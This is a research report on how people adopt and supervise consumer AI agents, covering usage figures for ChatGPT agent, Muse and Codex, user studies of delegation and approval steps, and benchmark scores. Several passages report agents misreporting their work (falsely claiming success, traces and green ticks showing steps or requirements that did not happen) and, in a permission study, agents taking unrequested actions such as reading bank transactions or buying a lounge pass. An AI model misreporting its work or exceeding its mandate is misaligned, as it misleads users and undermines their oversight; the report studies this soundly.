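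The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* reports that other users didn't know the agent existed, and that problems with speed, reliability and security made matters worse. It also cites the name as a cause. ChatGPT could already browse the web and write code, and OpenAI had also called its Deep Research feature an agent. The only really new part of "ChatGPT Agent" was the browser it operated, which wasn't reflected in the name.

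These reasons probably reinforced one another. A text box that accepts any goal doesn't show which goals the agent handles well. Users have to think of an errand, guess whether the agent can do it, and then watch it work. If the first attempt is slow or stalls at a login page, they have little reason to try a second errand. One inside source isn't enough to establish how many people left for each reason.

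OpenAI turned to specialised agents, such as Shopping Research, which recommends products. According to The Decoder, people understand what such an agent is for, and it is more reliable because its developers have fewer features to fit in. But OpenAI soon returned to general agents, with ChatGPT Work in July 2026 and Dots in September, so it evidently didn't conclude from ChatGPT agent that nobody wants a general agent.

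### The end of Atlas

When OpenAI released its Atlas browser for Mac in October 2025, it promised versions for Windows, iPhones and Android phones, but it never released them. In March 2026, the company announced that it would combine Atlas, the ChatGPT app and its programming agent Codex in one desktop application. It shut Atlas down on 9 August 2026.

Atlas's closing date is weaker evidence about demand than the fall in ChatGPT agent's users, because it doesn't show how many people used Atlas. Atlas was also hard to adopt, since people needed a Mac and a paid subscription to use its agent, and had to be willing to change browsers. A company might merge such a product into its main app because few people used it or because three separate apps confused people, and the merger alone doesn't show which.

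Together, the two cases show that many subscribers would try a browser agent once it was offered to them, but that the version OpenAI offered in 2025 didn't give most of them a reason to use it every week. They don't show how well an agent would do if it were faster, free, or able to suggest errands to the user.

### What the later totals count

By July 2026, OpenAI was reporting that ten million people a week used its agents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). The total combines Codex users with users of ChatGPT Work, which had launched less than two weeks earlier.

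Most of these people were using Codex, the coding agent. It had five million weekly users at the end of May, six million on 12 July and roughly eight million by mid-July. That leaves about two million who used ChatGPT Work but not Codex. ChatGPT Work's total could be higher, because OpenAI presumably counted each person who used both as one user. OpenAI had also reset its usage limits several times to encourage people. The Next Web notes that the figure is OpenAI's own estimate and doesn't show how many users pay or how often they come back.

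Three months later, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's agent, Muse, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). This total is not directly comparable with OpenAI's similar figure, because OpenAI counted people who had used a product in one week, while Meta counted everyone who had ever set up an account.

Suppose a woman downloads an agent app and creates an account. She asks the agent to change a train ticket, but gives up when the railway's website requires a password she has forgotten. She counts as a download, an account and a weekly user, although the agent hasn't completed anything for her. If she never returns, she drops out of the weekly count after seven days, but her account still counts until she deletes it.

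The four million people who used ChatGPT agent at its peak were paying for ChatGPT as a whole, and many had subscribed before the agent existed. Their subscriptions therefore don't show that anyone would have paid for the agent alone.

Completed tasks would be the best measure of an agent's usefulness, but none of these totals includes them. They are also harder to count because agents can falsely report success. Somebody has to check the result, for example by confirming that a ticket exists and has the right date.

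Weekly user counts depend on what counts as use. In Muse's fourth week, more than three million people prompted it at least once and more than four million used it in some way, according to The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, which drew on Meta's internal data. The other million or so may have opened the app or read something Muse had prepared, without asking for anything. An agent that sends its users suggestions can therefore gain weekly users while the number of errands stays the same.

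### Muse's first six weeks

*Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that people had downloaded Muse five million times by 1 October, just over three weeks after its launch, a level that only 23 apps had ever reported. On 21 October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that Muse had 10 million accounts and that a quarter of the people who had adopted it used it daily (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). That would be 2.5 million daily users.

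Zuckerberg also said that "this" was more than twice the level at which Threads, Meta's text-based social network, had started. He was probably comparing the share of people who use each product daily. He can't have meant the number of accounts, because Threads gained 100 million in its first week in 2023.

The United States and Canada have roughly 300 million adults, so 10 million accounts are equal to about 3% of that number, and four million weekly users to a little over 1%. These shares are much closer to the surveys that found single-digit use of agents than to the one that found 68%.

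Newcomers can make up much of a product's weekly user count while it is growing fast. Sensor Tower, a market research company, estimated that American downloads of Muse passed 10 million within 40 days of the launch, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026). About five million came after 1 October, or about two million a week. Everyone who tried the app once counted as a weekly user that week, so Muse could have had close to two million weekly users at that point even if nobody came back.

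The daily figure is better evidence of a habit. Two million downloads a week is about 300,000 a day, far fewer than the 2.5 million daily users, so most people who used Muse on a given day must have used it before. But they hadn't been using it for long, since about half of all downloads were less than three weeks old when Zuckerberg spoke.

Sensor Tower estimates that Muse's seven-day retention in the United States, the share of new users still using the app a week later, is 30%, according to EconoTimes. Some of the other users may have come back when they next had an errand. Sensor Tower makes its estimates from outside the company, so they are less exact than Meta's own records would be.

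Advertising may have brought in many of the newcomers, since Meta bought a lot of it. Sensor Tower estimated that Muse accounted for 23% of Meta's advertising spending in September and 39% in the first part of October. Over the same period, Muse rose from 73rd to 21st among American brands by how often people saw its ads. Meta can also draw on its own audience. An average of 3.64 billion people a day use Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp or Messenger, according to Veiga. ChatGPT agent, by contrast, was one of many features in ChatGPT, and some subscribers never noticed it.

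| | ChatGPT agent | Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Who could use it | Paying ChatGPT users | Anyone in the United States or Canada, free for most uses |
| Weekly users soon after launch | 4 million at the peak | More than 4 million in the fourth week |
| Next figure | Fewer than 1 million weekly users a few months later | About 2.5 million daily users after six weeks |
| Main use | Many people couldn't think of one | Shopping |

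Muse appears to have done better at helping users find uses for an agent. Meta says it suggests ideas itself, so users don't have to think of every errand. When Meta opened Muse in the European Union on 7 December 2026, it advertised specific tasks, such as booking a ski weekend in the French Alps or finding clothes in Milan that the user had saved from Instagram videos (Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026)).

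According to Osmonbekov, people use Muse most often for shopping, and the average purchase is over $200. Stripe, which handles Muse's payments, had to raise credit limits in the first week because people were buying more than expected. In surveys, people had ranked buying things near the bottom of the tasks they would hand over.

Part of the explanation is that Muse asks for approval before it pays, unlike the agents in most of those surveys. People who set up an agent in its first six weeks are also more willing than the general public. "Shopping" may include looking for products as well as buying them, and a few expensive orders can raise an average a lot. *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the $200 figure for a narrower group, the little over a quarter of engaged users who had bought something through Muse. Without the number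 of purchases, the average doesn't show how common buying is.

Сизов reports that Zuckerberg named personal organisation, including connecting Muse to email and calendars, as another popular use, and took this as a sign that users trust Muse's security. It shows that some people will give an agent access to their mailbox, which many survey respondents seemed reluctant to do. It doesn't show that they let Muse send email, since some may have given it read-only access.

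Six weeks is too short to tell whether Muse will keep its users. ChatGPT agent also had about four million weekly users soon after launch, and its decline became visible only over the following months. Dots and the free version of Tasks in Gemini are even newer, so even a very high user count for either would not show whether it will keep its users. The most useful measure for Muse would be how many of the people who joined in September still use it in the spring, when Meta may be spending less on advertising it.

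### What people ask agents to do

Logs of what people ask agents to do are more helpful than user totals, which can't show whether people use agents for errands or for something else. In 2025, Yang and colleagues studied how people adopted and used the agent in Comet, Perplexity's browser. Early use was broad, covering productivity, learning, shopping, media, careers and travel, according to a summary in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026). People used the agent in their private lives, at work and for education.

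However, *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) notes that productivity and learning dominated use in the same study. Comet's users more often wanted help with work or study than with shopping or travel, the usual examples in advertisements for browser agents. A student who has an agent go through course material counts as an agent user, but may never let it book or buy anything. Comet's early users had also chosen to install a new browser from an AI company, so they were probably keener on AI than most people.

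Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, counted the tools that people build for agents. Most large AI companies now support a common standard for connectors, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A program that follows it, called an MCP server, offers an agent one or more tools, such as "search for tickets" or "send an email". Stein gathered 177,436 of these tools from public collections, covering November 2024 to February 2026, and used an automated classifier to sort them by what they do and which kind of work they support.

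Published tools may go unused, so Stein also gathered download figures for 3,854 servers containing 42,498 tools. Software development accounted for 67% of the published tools and 90% of the downloads. Financial and administrative tools were also popular, but were downloaded far less.

The 90% figure overstates programming's share of agent use in general. Programmers download MCP servers from the same libraries they use for other code, whereas someone who connects Gmail to Muse taps a button and isn't counted. Stein also couldn't see whether anyone used a tool after downloading it.

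The change over time is more relevant to ordinary users. Stein separated tools that only read or analyse data from action tools, which change something, such as by editing a file or sending a message. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use in 16 months. Much of the increase came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. The most popular high-stakes server with users around the world manages Google Workspace accounts and can send email.

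Developers' tools sometimes appear well before the consumer versions. A programmer published an unofficial connector for Google Calendar in December 2024. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added one to its chatbot the following April, and OpenAI did so in August. If that pattern holds, the growth in action tools up to early 2026 was an early sign of the consumer agents that Meta, Google and OpenAI launched later that year. But that growth reflects what programmers expected agents to do, and the public may not want the same things.

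### Why coding agents spread sooner

Coding agents are the obvious comparison, because they use similar models and have grown quickly. Johnston and colleagues analysed how people used Codex, which OpenAI first released in April 2025. They sorted requests with automated classifiers, so no researcher had to read users' messages. The number of weekly users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026.

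The study compares people with personal accounts, people with accounts through an organisation, and OpenAI's workers. Its June figures cover everyone who had used ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days. The study measures output in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces.

| Group | Share who used Codex | Codex's share of their output |
|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% |
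| Organisations' accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI workers | Almost all | 99.8% |

Among people with personal accounts, coding agents are therefore also a niche product. ChatGPT agent reached 0.6% of ChatGPT's users in its best weeks, and Codex had reached less than 1% of personal users after more than a year, even when counted over four weeks instead of one. Unlike ChatGPT agent, Codex kept growing, and its users rely on it heavily. That less than 1% of personal users accounted for about a sixth of the output. Agents produce a lot of text for each task, so output overstates how useful they are, but people who use Codex this much clearly have work for it.

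One reason is that code is easier to check. Johnston and colleagues describe software development as an area where AI's output is useful, economically important and comparatively easy to verify. A programmer can test the changed program and go back to the old version if it fails. A traveller can check a flight's date and price before paying, but can't undo the purchase of a nonrefundable ticket.

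Coding agents have spread even though they make mistakes. Baumann and colleagues collected real sessions from programmers working on open-source software and found that users often correct their agents. Programmers are well placed to do this because they understand the work and can usually fix a fault themselves. Someone whose agent has booked the wrong hotel may instead have to phone the hotel and ask for a refund.

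Programming tasks are also larger. The share of personal Codex users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Ten minutes of supervision is worthwhile if the agent does a day's work. The wedding trip described earlier needed at least six interventions from the user, and an experienced traveller could probably have booked it by hand in an hour. For a small errand, such as ordering a phone charger, explaining the task and approving the payment may take as long as doing the errand by hand.

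Programmers also have new tasks every day, so they rarely have the problem that hurt ChatGPT agent, which was that users didn't know what to use it for. About 27% of Codex users use "skills", which are saved instructions for complicated work that they can reuse and share. Most errands don't repeat in the same form often enough for saved instructions to be useful. Email is an exception because it arrives every day and needs much the same treatment each time, so email agents have a better chance of becoming a habit than agents for booking travel.

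All three groups could use Codex, yet the share who did ranged from under 1% to almost everyone, which suggests that model quality isn't the only obstacle. Johnston and colleagues argue that adoption depends on access to the right files and systems, managers' expectations, workers' skills, and ways of reviewing the results. Companies can arrange all of these for their staff. A person at home has to connect the accounts, learn what the agent can do, and check its work without that support.

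That argument is partly persuasive, but the groups also have different needs. Somebody who asks ChatGPT for recipes has no code to write, and better access to files wouldn't change that. OpenAI's workers are an extreme case because they can use Codex without limits and often exchange advice about it. All six researchers worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors, and the company has an interest in showing that its agents change how people work. The user numbers are still the best available for comparing an agent with a chatbot from the same company, and the result for personal accounts is unfavorable.

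Coding agents are spreading beyond programmers. The number of Codex users who mainly do something other than programming has grown faster than the number of developers, and by July 2026 more than a million people were using it for work outside software, according to The Next Web. Some also use it for hobbies, personal finances or education. Ordinary users could come to agents through their jobs, if people who learn to delegate a spreadsheet at work try the same with a phone bill at home. That had not happened widely in June 2026, since most Codex use on personal accounts was still programming.

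## What user studies show when people hand over a task

Researchers who watch people use an agent can see what usage records leave out, such as what someone asked for, where the agent got stuck and whether anyone noticed a mistake. Most of these studies had between 8 and 50 participants, and many recruited students or people who work in technology, so they are better evidence of how delegation goes wrong than of how often it does.

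### New users with Operator and Manus

*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026) begins by sorting the advertised uses of 102 products marketed to the general public as AI agents into three overlapping groups. "Orchestration" means operating other software, for example to book travel. "Creation" means making things such as slides or websites, and "insight" means research and recommendations. The researchers relied on the marketing, so some of the products may not be agents in the strict sense.

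They then chose one task for each group and asked 31 people to try two of the three. The tasks were to plan a three-day holiday with flights and a place to stay, make slides for a ten-minute talk, and decide how best to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. Most participants used chatbots often, but none had used an agent. In hour-long video calls, they worked with OpenAI's Operator or Manus, a general-purpose agent that can operate a browser and handle files, and described their thoughts as they went.

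Most people completed their tasks and liked the agents. They rated the agents on the System Usability Scale, a short questionnaire scored out of 100.

| Task | Operator | Manus |
|---|---|---|
| Plan a holiday | 88.8 | 78.0 |
| Spend $2,000 | 84.2 | 71.2 |
| Make slides | 69.8 | 90.6 |

Each score comes from only 9 to 13 people, and the gap on the $2,000 task could easily be due to chance. The researchers also picked tasks they knew the agents could do, so the scores may be more favourable than they would be for real-life errands. Even so, participants ran into five kinds of problem.

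Many participants didn't know what the agent could do or how much to tell it. Some typed only the first step, expecting to give the next one later, and the agent treated that step as the whole job. Others wrote very long instructions because they thought everything depended on the first message. When Operator asked people to take over and sign in to Google Slides, some thought they had to make the slides themselves, and one of them complained, "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me."

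The agents also acted as if people trusted them more than they did. One participant didn't want to hand over a Google account. Another was annoyed that the agent hadn't asked about hotel room preferences, such as one bed or two.

Participants wanted to work with the agents in different ways, and the agents didn't adapt. Several people asked for a pause or stop button. One asked for a slide deck about bats and got little more than a series of pictures, as if the speaker were already an expert. To another, removing one block of text seemed to take longer than making the seven other slides.

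Participants found it tiring both to follow what the agent was doing and to tell it what they wanted. Some found the progress reports overwhelming, while others wanted them but couldn't pick out the important parts. Many preferred to choose their own flights because they couldn't easily explain how they weigh frequent-flyer miles against stops and departure times.

Finally, the agents were bad at recognising their own failures. Fourteen of the 31 participants met at least one technical error, such as a website that blocked the agent as a bot. Operator often froze then without showing an error message, and some people didn't realise anything was wrong. Manus recommended courses that didn't exist.

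OpenAI has since replaced Operator, possibly ending the silent freezing, but several of the other problems also appeared in other agents. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people use Manus, the open-source agent Browser Use and Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent. Seven of the eight disliked finding out only at the end that the agent had gone wrong. ChatGPT agent let users take control at any time, but six people said they didn't know when to look. In one case, the agent's list of steps recorded clicking the date 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July.

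*"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies* (2026) describes how a technology expert with low vision used Perplexity's Comet. He thought it could make the web less laborious to use, but again had limited control over what it did. Uncertainty about what to ask for also remained a problem after Operator, and was the main reason people gave up ChatGPT agent.

### Whether people notice errors

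Most agents keep a trace, a record of their work that may include the plan, a description of each step and screenshots. Companies offer it so users can check what the agent did. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can use traces to find errors. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using Microsoft's experimental browser agent Magentic-UI.

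In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. In another task, a participant ordering pizza added garlic puffs and fries. The trace recorded three items going into the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two.

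The full trace was long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter versions for the second study. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A "citation" version explained the answer in a paragraph with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed, for example that the family would bring no guests. Participants then judged finished tasks.

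Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification, which also took the most time. The tasks differed between the versions, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the participants' explanations support the ranking. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart shows little except the process, which can look reasonable even when the agent has misread a price.

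For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the specification and linked each requirement to the matching part of the trace. They compared it with the ordinary trace, giving each participant two correct and two incorrect answers with each display. People who caught an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display, compared with 271 with the ordinary trace. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%.

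The published averages imply that even this small gain came only from participants no longer rejecting correct answers, which they had done twice with the old display. They accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. With the new one, their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The green ticks beside each requirement may have contributed, because the display showed a tick whenever the agent recorded a requirement as met, even if it wasn't.

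These participants worked in technology, knew their job was to look for errors and had about five minutes for each answer. Someone checking a hotel booking on a phone will probably miss more. Errors with a visible result are easier to catch. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of manipulative website designs, 70% of people supervising an agent noticed and removed an extra item that had appeared in the shopping cart. But they concentrated on the path the agent had chosen and became less aware of other manipulation on the page.

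### When to check

A check partway through can stop an error before the agent builds on it. Suppose a task has ten steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the user checks only at the end, about four times in ten they have to search all ten steps for the mistake, and the agent has to redo everything after it. Adding a check after step five limits each search to five steps, but the user then has to check twice on every task.

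Zhou and colleagues turned this trade-off into a formula. For each possible place to check, it adds the time needed to confirm that all is well to the expected time lost to an error. That expected loss is the chance of the error multiplied by the time needed to find it, explain the correction and wait for the agent to redo the work. A program then works backwards from the last step to find the set of checks that takes the least total time. The less reliable the agent, the more checks this set includes.

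One study tested the effect of adding checks during a task, using 48 people and three simulated tasks: filling a shopping cart, editing images and playing a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the extra checks cut task completion time by 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. The researchers had planted errors for people to find, which favours frequent checks. The checks would save less time with an agent that rarely makes mistakes.

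People are also willing to check only so often. One participant in the earlier group of eight said that if every step needed checking, "I'd rather do it myself".

### Email and other actions that people can't take back

People who let AI write their email usually ask a chatbot for a draft and then edit it by hand in a mail program, according to *PersonaMail* (2026), which tested a drafting tool with 16 people. An email agent can remove that second step.

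In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had twenty computer science students use OpenClaw for five tasks: finding a payment deadline in a folder, emailing a professor, comparing internship offers, planning two days of work and checking which file to submit for a grade. The agent wrote the email from meeting notes and sent it without first showing it to the student.

All 20 students named the lack of confirmation as a risk. On a five-point scale, they rated how much they wanted the agent to ask first at an average of 4.65 for the email and no more than 2.85 for any other task. They also trusted the agent least with the email, at 3.10. One student had told OpenClaw to send the message once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review.

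The wish for approval was lowest for the submission check, at 2.40, although the researchers had expected this task to have the highest stakes because a wrong file could lose a student marks. The agent only recommended a file, and the student could look at it before submitting. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people want control mainly over actions that can't be undone and that others will see. They use the term "delegation regret" for the discomfort people feel when an agent does the job well but acts without permission.

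The email was also rated lowest for success, at 3.70, so some of the distrust may have been about its quality. The tasks differed in several other ways, and the students were using a test account and made-up documents. But 18 of them specifically wanted a preview, and a better-written email wouldn't have given them one.

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) found a similar wish among 289 American adults who had used AI before. Between them, the participants judged 45 everyday uses of agents, and communication and travel were among the areas they were most willing to delegate. In their written answers, many were happy for AI to do most of the work as long as a person made the final decision. An agent that drafts and waits for approval, as Muse does, would satisfy most of these people.

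### The dilemma of approval steps

An agent that asks about everything leaves much of the work to the user, who soon stops reading the questions. Meta's executives gave this as their reason for letting Muse carry out some actions without asking. But if an agent asks about very little, the user may not discover an error until the money is gone.

Regular users of agents say they stop reading permission requests. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users said they read the requests carefully, and 13 said they choose "Always Allow" just to make them go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents that handle files, mostly for programmers. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of questions in one session. Programmers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also said they click through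 familiar requests when short of time. A long record of approvals is therefore poor evidence that someone trusts an agent.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested three ways of asking for permission with 113 Americans who don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions to deal with email, a calendar and a trip to the airport. Eleven were necessary. The other seven, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond the request.

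One group had to approve every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed harmless actions and referred the rest to the user, including all seven actions that nobody had requested. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

| | Approve everything | AI review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
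| Total time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions stopped | 60% | 54% | 40% |

People with the AI review got fewer questions and spent about 12 seconds on each, compared with 8 for people without it, but they approved slightly more of the unrequested actions. The sessions lasted around 11 minutes, so they can't show how people behave after months of questions.

Having participants write rules helped least because they mostly postponed the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent then asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Perhaps having written rules made them feel protected. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so the comparison is not entirely fair. Unrequested actions are also not necessarily harmful. Almost everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight,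 and many would presumably have been glad it did.

What an agent tells users when it asks for permission seems to matter more than how often it asks. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) criticises products that ask only "Allow this action?", because the user has to guess what is at stake. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of adding information. Its 80 volunteers made 960 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

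In one example, the user wants to send an auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file called report.csv and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look fine, so the user can't spot the problem from an ordinary approval request.

| What the approval request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
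| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, original instruction and full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Giving people more information roughly halved the share of unsafe requests they approved, but it also doubled the time they needed and led them to reject a few more safe requests. The last version's advantage over the full log is small enough to be due to chance. Half of the requests participants saw were unsafe, whereas almost every request at home is harmless, so people there have much less reason to stay alert.

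At 33 seconds each, the 18 questions in Yan's simulated day would take about ten minutes, compared with the two and a half minutes people actually spent. Few users would accept that for a handful of small errands. They might accept 33 seconds each for two or three questions, which favours putting detailed approval steps just before the agent sends, pays or deletes something. The supervisors in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* almost always examined the agent's work when it asked them to confirm an order, but otherwise tended to accept its choices.

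Even if the agent asks a good question before payment, it comes too late to prevent wasted work and won't help the user catch a mistake that looks plausible. A user who sees "hotel, two nights, $310" may approve it without knowing that a cheaper room was available next door.

### Agents that learn what their users want

An agent that knew its user's preferences could ask fewer questions. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026), 12 people in Britain helped build one for home energy, where an agent might one day choose tariffs or decide when to charge a car. Each participant filled in a survey, and an AI model used the answers to write a personal description. In an interview, participants corrected the description, compared their own answers to a few questions with the agent's, and had the agent adjusted where the two differed too much.

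Afterwards, 10 of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. Fell then asked the participants and their agents a new set of questions separately. Some agents agreed with their participant on almost everything and others on very little. The participants sometimes gave neutral answers, but the agents never did. The agents also resembled one another more than the participants did.

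People and their agents differed most on a proposal to charge electric cars more slowly when little renewable power is available. Whenever the two took opposite sides, the agent was in favour and the person against. People worried about needing the car in an emergency, while the agents focused on the benefits for the electricity grid. The interviews hadn't covered car charging, so the agents relied on general principles.

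Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". Participants mostly saw answers that matched or had already been corrected in the interview, and they never saw the results of the later test. They had helped make the agent and may have wanted it to succeed. Some adopted its opinion because it seemed better expressed than their own.

The study had no group that received a finished agent without helping to build it, so it can't prove that taking part raised trust. People's views on unfamiliar subjects also change from day to day, which would produce some disagreement anyway. But the findings are consistent with an earlier experiment by He and colleagues, which had 248 participants and covered tasks such as booking flights and making payments. According to a summary by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, involving users in the planning did not help them judge when to trust the agent.

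The risk with consumer agents is that they may get wrong the preferences a user has never tested them on. An agent that has learnt someone's favourite airline may seem to have learnt their other travel preferences too, but then choose a connection they would have refused.

### The arithmetic of delegation

Whether delegation saves time depends on how often the agent fails and how much each failure costs. Suppose a task takes 20 minutes by hand. With an agent, the user spends 10 minutes on giving instructions, approving actions and checking the result. An error takes 60 minutes to put right, for example because the user has to phone a hotel and argue for a refund. If *p* is the share of tasks that go wrong, the average number of minutes saved is:

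20 − 10 − 60*p* = 10 − 60*p*

Delegation saves 4 minutes per task at an error rate of 10% but loses 2 minutes at 20%. It breaks even at an error rate of 10 ÷ 60, or about 17%.

Small errands leave much less room for error. If ordering a phone charger takes 5 minutes by hand and 4 with an agent, one error that takes an hour to fix cancels the time saved on 60 orders. An agent that does a two-hour job in 20 minutes would save time even if every attempt needed an hour of repairs.

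This sum counts every error as missed, but in practice checking catches some. Suppose that checking takes 4 of the 10 minutes and catches 13 of 24 errors, as in the experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, and that the user then does the task by hand in 20 minutes.

| Agent's error rate | Minutes saved without checking | Minutes saved with checking |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.0 | 8.1 |
| 10% | 8.0 | 6.2 |
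| 20% | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 30% | −4.0 | −1.5 |

If the agent's error rate is below about 18%, users save more time on average by skipping the check. Clicking through approval steps can therefore be a reasonable habit for small errands, but it is a bad one when mistakes are serious. If a mistake wastes ten hours instead of one, checking saves time on average once the agent fails in slightly more than 1% of tasks. Users form the habit on tasks where mistakes are minor and may keep it for tasks where they are serious.

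The sum also leaves out the mistakes people make by hand and the tasks they would otherwise never get round to, such as disputing a small charge, both of which count in the agent's favour. Waiting takes up none of the user's time if they can do something else, as many participants in the Magentic-UI study wanted to, but it does if they have to stay close by for the next question. An average doesn't show rare disasters, such as a private message sent to the wrong person, which can't be fixed no matter how much time the user spends.

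Saving time is only one of the reasons people delegate a task or keep it. Wheeler and colleagues found that people were less willing to hand over a task if they thought automation would make it less fulfilling. Someone who enjoys planning holidays gains little from an agent that does it faster. An agent that phones the insurance company may be welcome to a person who dreads the call, even if it saves no time.

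Setting up an agent also takes time. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) quotes OpenClaw users who gave up during installation or decided that "the time sink just wasn't worth it". OpenClaw is harder to install than Muse or Gemini, but every agent needs permissions, logins and some practice. If that takes two hours and each task saves 4 minutes, the user has to delegate 30 tasks to break even. That might take a month with email, but it would take two and a half years for someone who only delegates one travel booking a month.

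## What performance tests show about finishing a task correctly

Delegating the 20-minute task in the earlier example saved time only if the agent failed less than about one time in six. Researchers measure how often agents fail with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that they give to many agents under the same conditions. The best agents now complete about 90% of the tasks in a widely used benchmark of desktop work, but only a little over half of the tasks in a new benchmark built from everyday requests.

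### Copies of websites and live sites

Testers can run an agent on a real website or on a copy they build. WebArena, one of the best-known benchmarks, has 812 tasks on four web applications that run entirely on the testers' machines, according to *WebForge* (2026). REAL, another benchmark, has 112 tasks on copies of 11 websites, including those of an airline and a ride-hailing service. On a copy, an agent can book a flight without anyone paying for it, and every agent sees the same pages.

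Success is also easier to judge on a copy of a website. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which reuses tasks from REAL, requires one food order to include a pizza and total less than $30. A script can check the finished order and return a pass or a fail. Such scripts are precise, but *CAP* (2026) points out that somebody has to write one for each task.

On a live site, the tester can't look inside the site's database, so another AI model often judges the result from screenshots or the agent's answer. The score then depends partly on the judge. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of an AI judge on the same 50 pieces of work, and they gave average scores of 50%, 61% and 67%. Only the strictest judge had the results of separate checks, including whether the web pages the agent cited supported its claims.

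Live sites also change. *WebForge* cites an earlier study in which 12% of sampled web tasks had expired within a year. Some sites block agents, and researchers tend to drop those tasks. *PersonaCUABench* left out 12 live tasks because the site blocked automated access or didn't load. Excluding them makes sense for comparing models, but it removes failures from the results that real users would run into.

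Agents can perform much better on easy pages than on the open web. *FP-Agent* (2026) tested agents on pages built for the study, where the tasks were booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. Every agent finished every task, typically within three minutes, even though the flight form had date pickers and drop-down menus. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) reports that agents complete far fewer tasks on live sites than earlier results suggested. It adds that failures there reflect both the agent's limits and the site's restrictions.

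Some causes of failure have become less of a problem. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) reports that in October 2025 OpenAI's Atlas browser often chose the wrong day on a small pop-up calendar, and sometimes kept trying for several minutes. Vardanyan, who founded a company that makes a browser agent, attributes the errors to the size of the targets, since each day was only 24 pixels wide. Newer models are better at finding small targets. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating the right item in a screenshot, compared with 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

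### Scores on computer tasks

OSWorld-Verified tests whether an agent can operate a whole computer. Its 369 tasks involve files, spreadsheets, creative software and system settings on a Linux desktop, and people complete 72.4% of them, according to gentic.news, a site that tracks AI benchmarks.

Scores have risen quickly. In January 2025, OpenAI reported 38.1% for the model behind Operator on the original version of the test, which its developers have since corrected. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, reached 62.9% on the corrected version, according to gentic.news. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% and the leading system, Intelligence-Indeed Agent, had reached 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). Several stronger models have been released since.

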